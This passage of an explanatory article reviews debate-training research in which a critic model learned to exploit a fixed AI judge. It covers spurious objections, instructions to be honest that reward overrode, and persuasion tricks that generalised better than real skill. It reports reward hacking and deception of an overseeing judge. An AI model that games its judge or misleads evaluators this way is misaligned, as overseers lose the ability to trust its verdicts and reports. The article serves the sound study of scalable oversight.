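This helps explain why the later speeches added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Their best judges could check an objection themselves, and their critics had not learned to win. A judge who can't check objections has to rely on someone else to answer the bad ones, and only Alice could do that in these debates.

### When the critic fools the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit on his critiques, he won almost every debate in preliminary runs, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but may also have stopped him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Telling Bob to be honest and to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because his rewards soon overrode the instruction.

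In another test, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob. He learned to recognise correct solutions fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. His difficulty was therefore in persuading this judge of the truth rather than in finding errors.

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about Bob's honesty. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who may even lie as long as the pressure improves Alice's solutions. They are less happy with his critiques, which often did little more than insist that Alice was wrong.

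Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and found a more pronounced version of the same split. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won by raising spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training.

Training on a judge's verdicts can improve a solver's mathematics even when many verdicts are wrong, because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose a critic pressures the judge into rejecting 80% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The solver still does better by being correct, even though most of its correct solutions are rejected. But someone relying on the verdict for a particular question would learn very little about whether the solution was correct. Debate may therefore be a reasonable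 way to train a truthful solver even if it is a poor way to decide who is right.

The search for weaknesses seemed to level off during training. When the researchers had earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob play each other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through. Bob's critiques were limited to 100 words, though, and with looser rules he might have kept finding new ways to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimisation to find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts it.

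Debaters may also learn the judge's weaknesses more easily than the subject. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that exploiting a flaw in the judge may work on almost any question, whereas each mathematical method helps with only a few. A judge who is sound on most subjects could therefore still have one weakness that a debater can exploit in almost all of them.

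### Which results may hold for people

A critic who knows no more than the judge probably won't help a person much either. The difference between checking a critique and trusting it also applies to people. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors, for example, seem to have treated an opposing expert's criticism as just one more opinion.

There is less reason to think that people can do without rebuttals. The models in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could see the whole problem and could often test an objection with a single example. Human judges who could not read the story being debated had to rely on the debaters for evidence, and some reached the wrong answer because they stopped too early. Mathematics and programming problems also have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that in more subjective areas a judge will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

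The weaknesses these debaters found are specific to particular models, and many of the tricks that exploit them would probably not work on a person. When the researchers read the transcripts, they saw that many of Bob's attempts to sway the judge were superficial, but they would not have noticed any trick that also worked on them. Training can also exploit people's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

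Human judges can also change, whereas the judge in the DeepMind experiment was fixed, so the same trick could fool it thousands of times. However, people seldom learn when they were wrong, and their verdicts are too slow and expensive for training on long tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect AI systems to do most of the judging, while people design the rules and audit the results. The auditors would have an advantage over the model judge as long as the debaters had adapted to the model and not to them.
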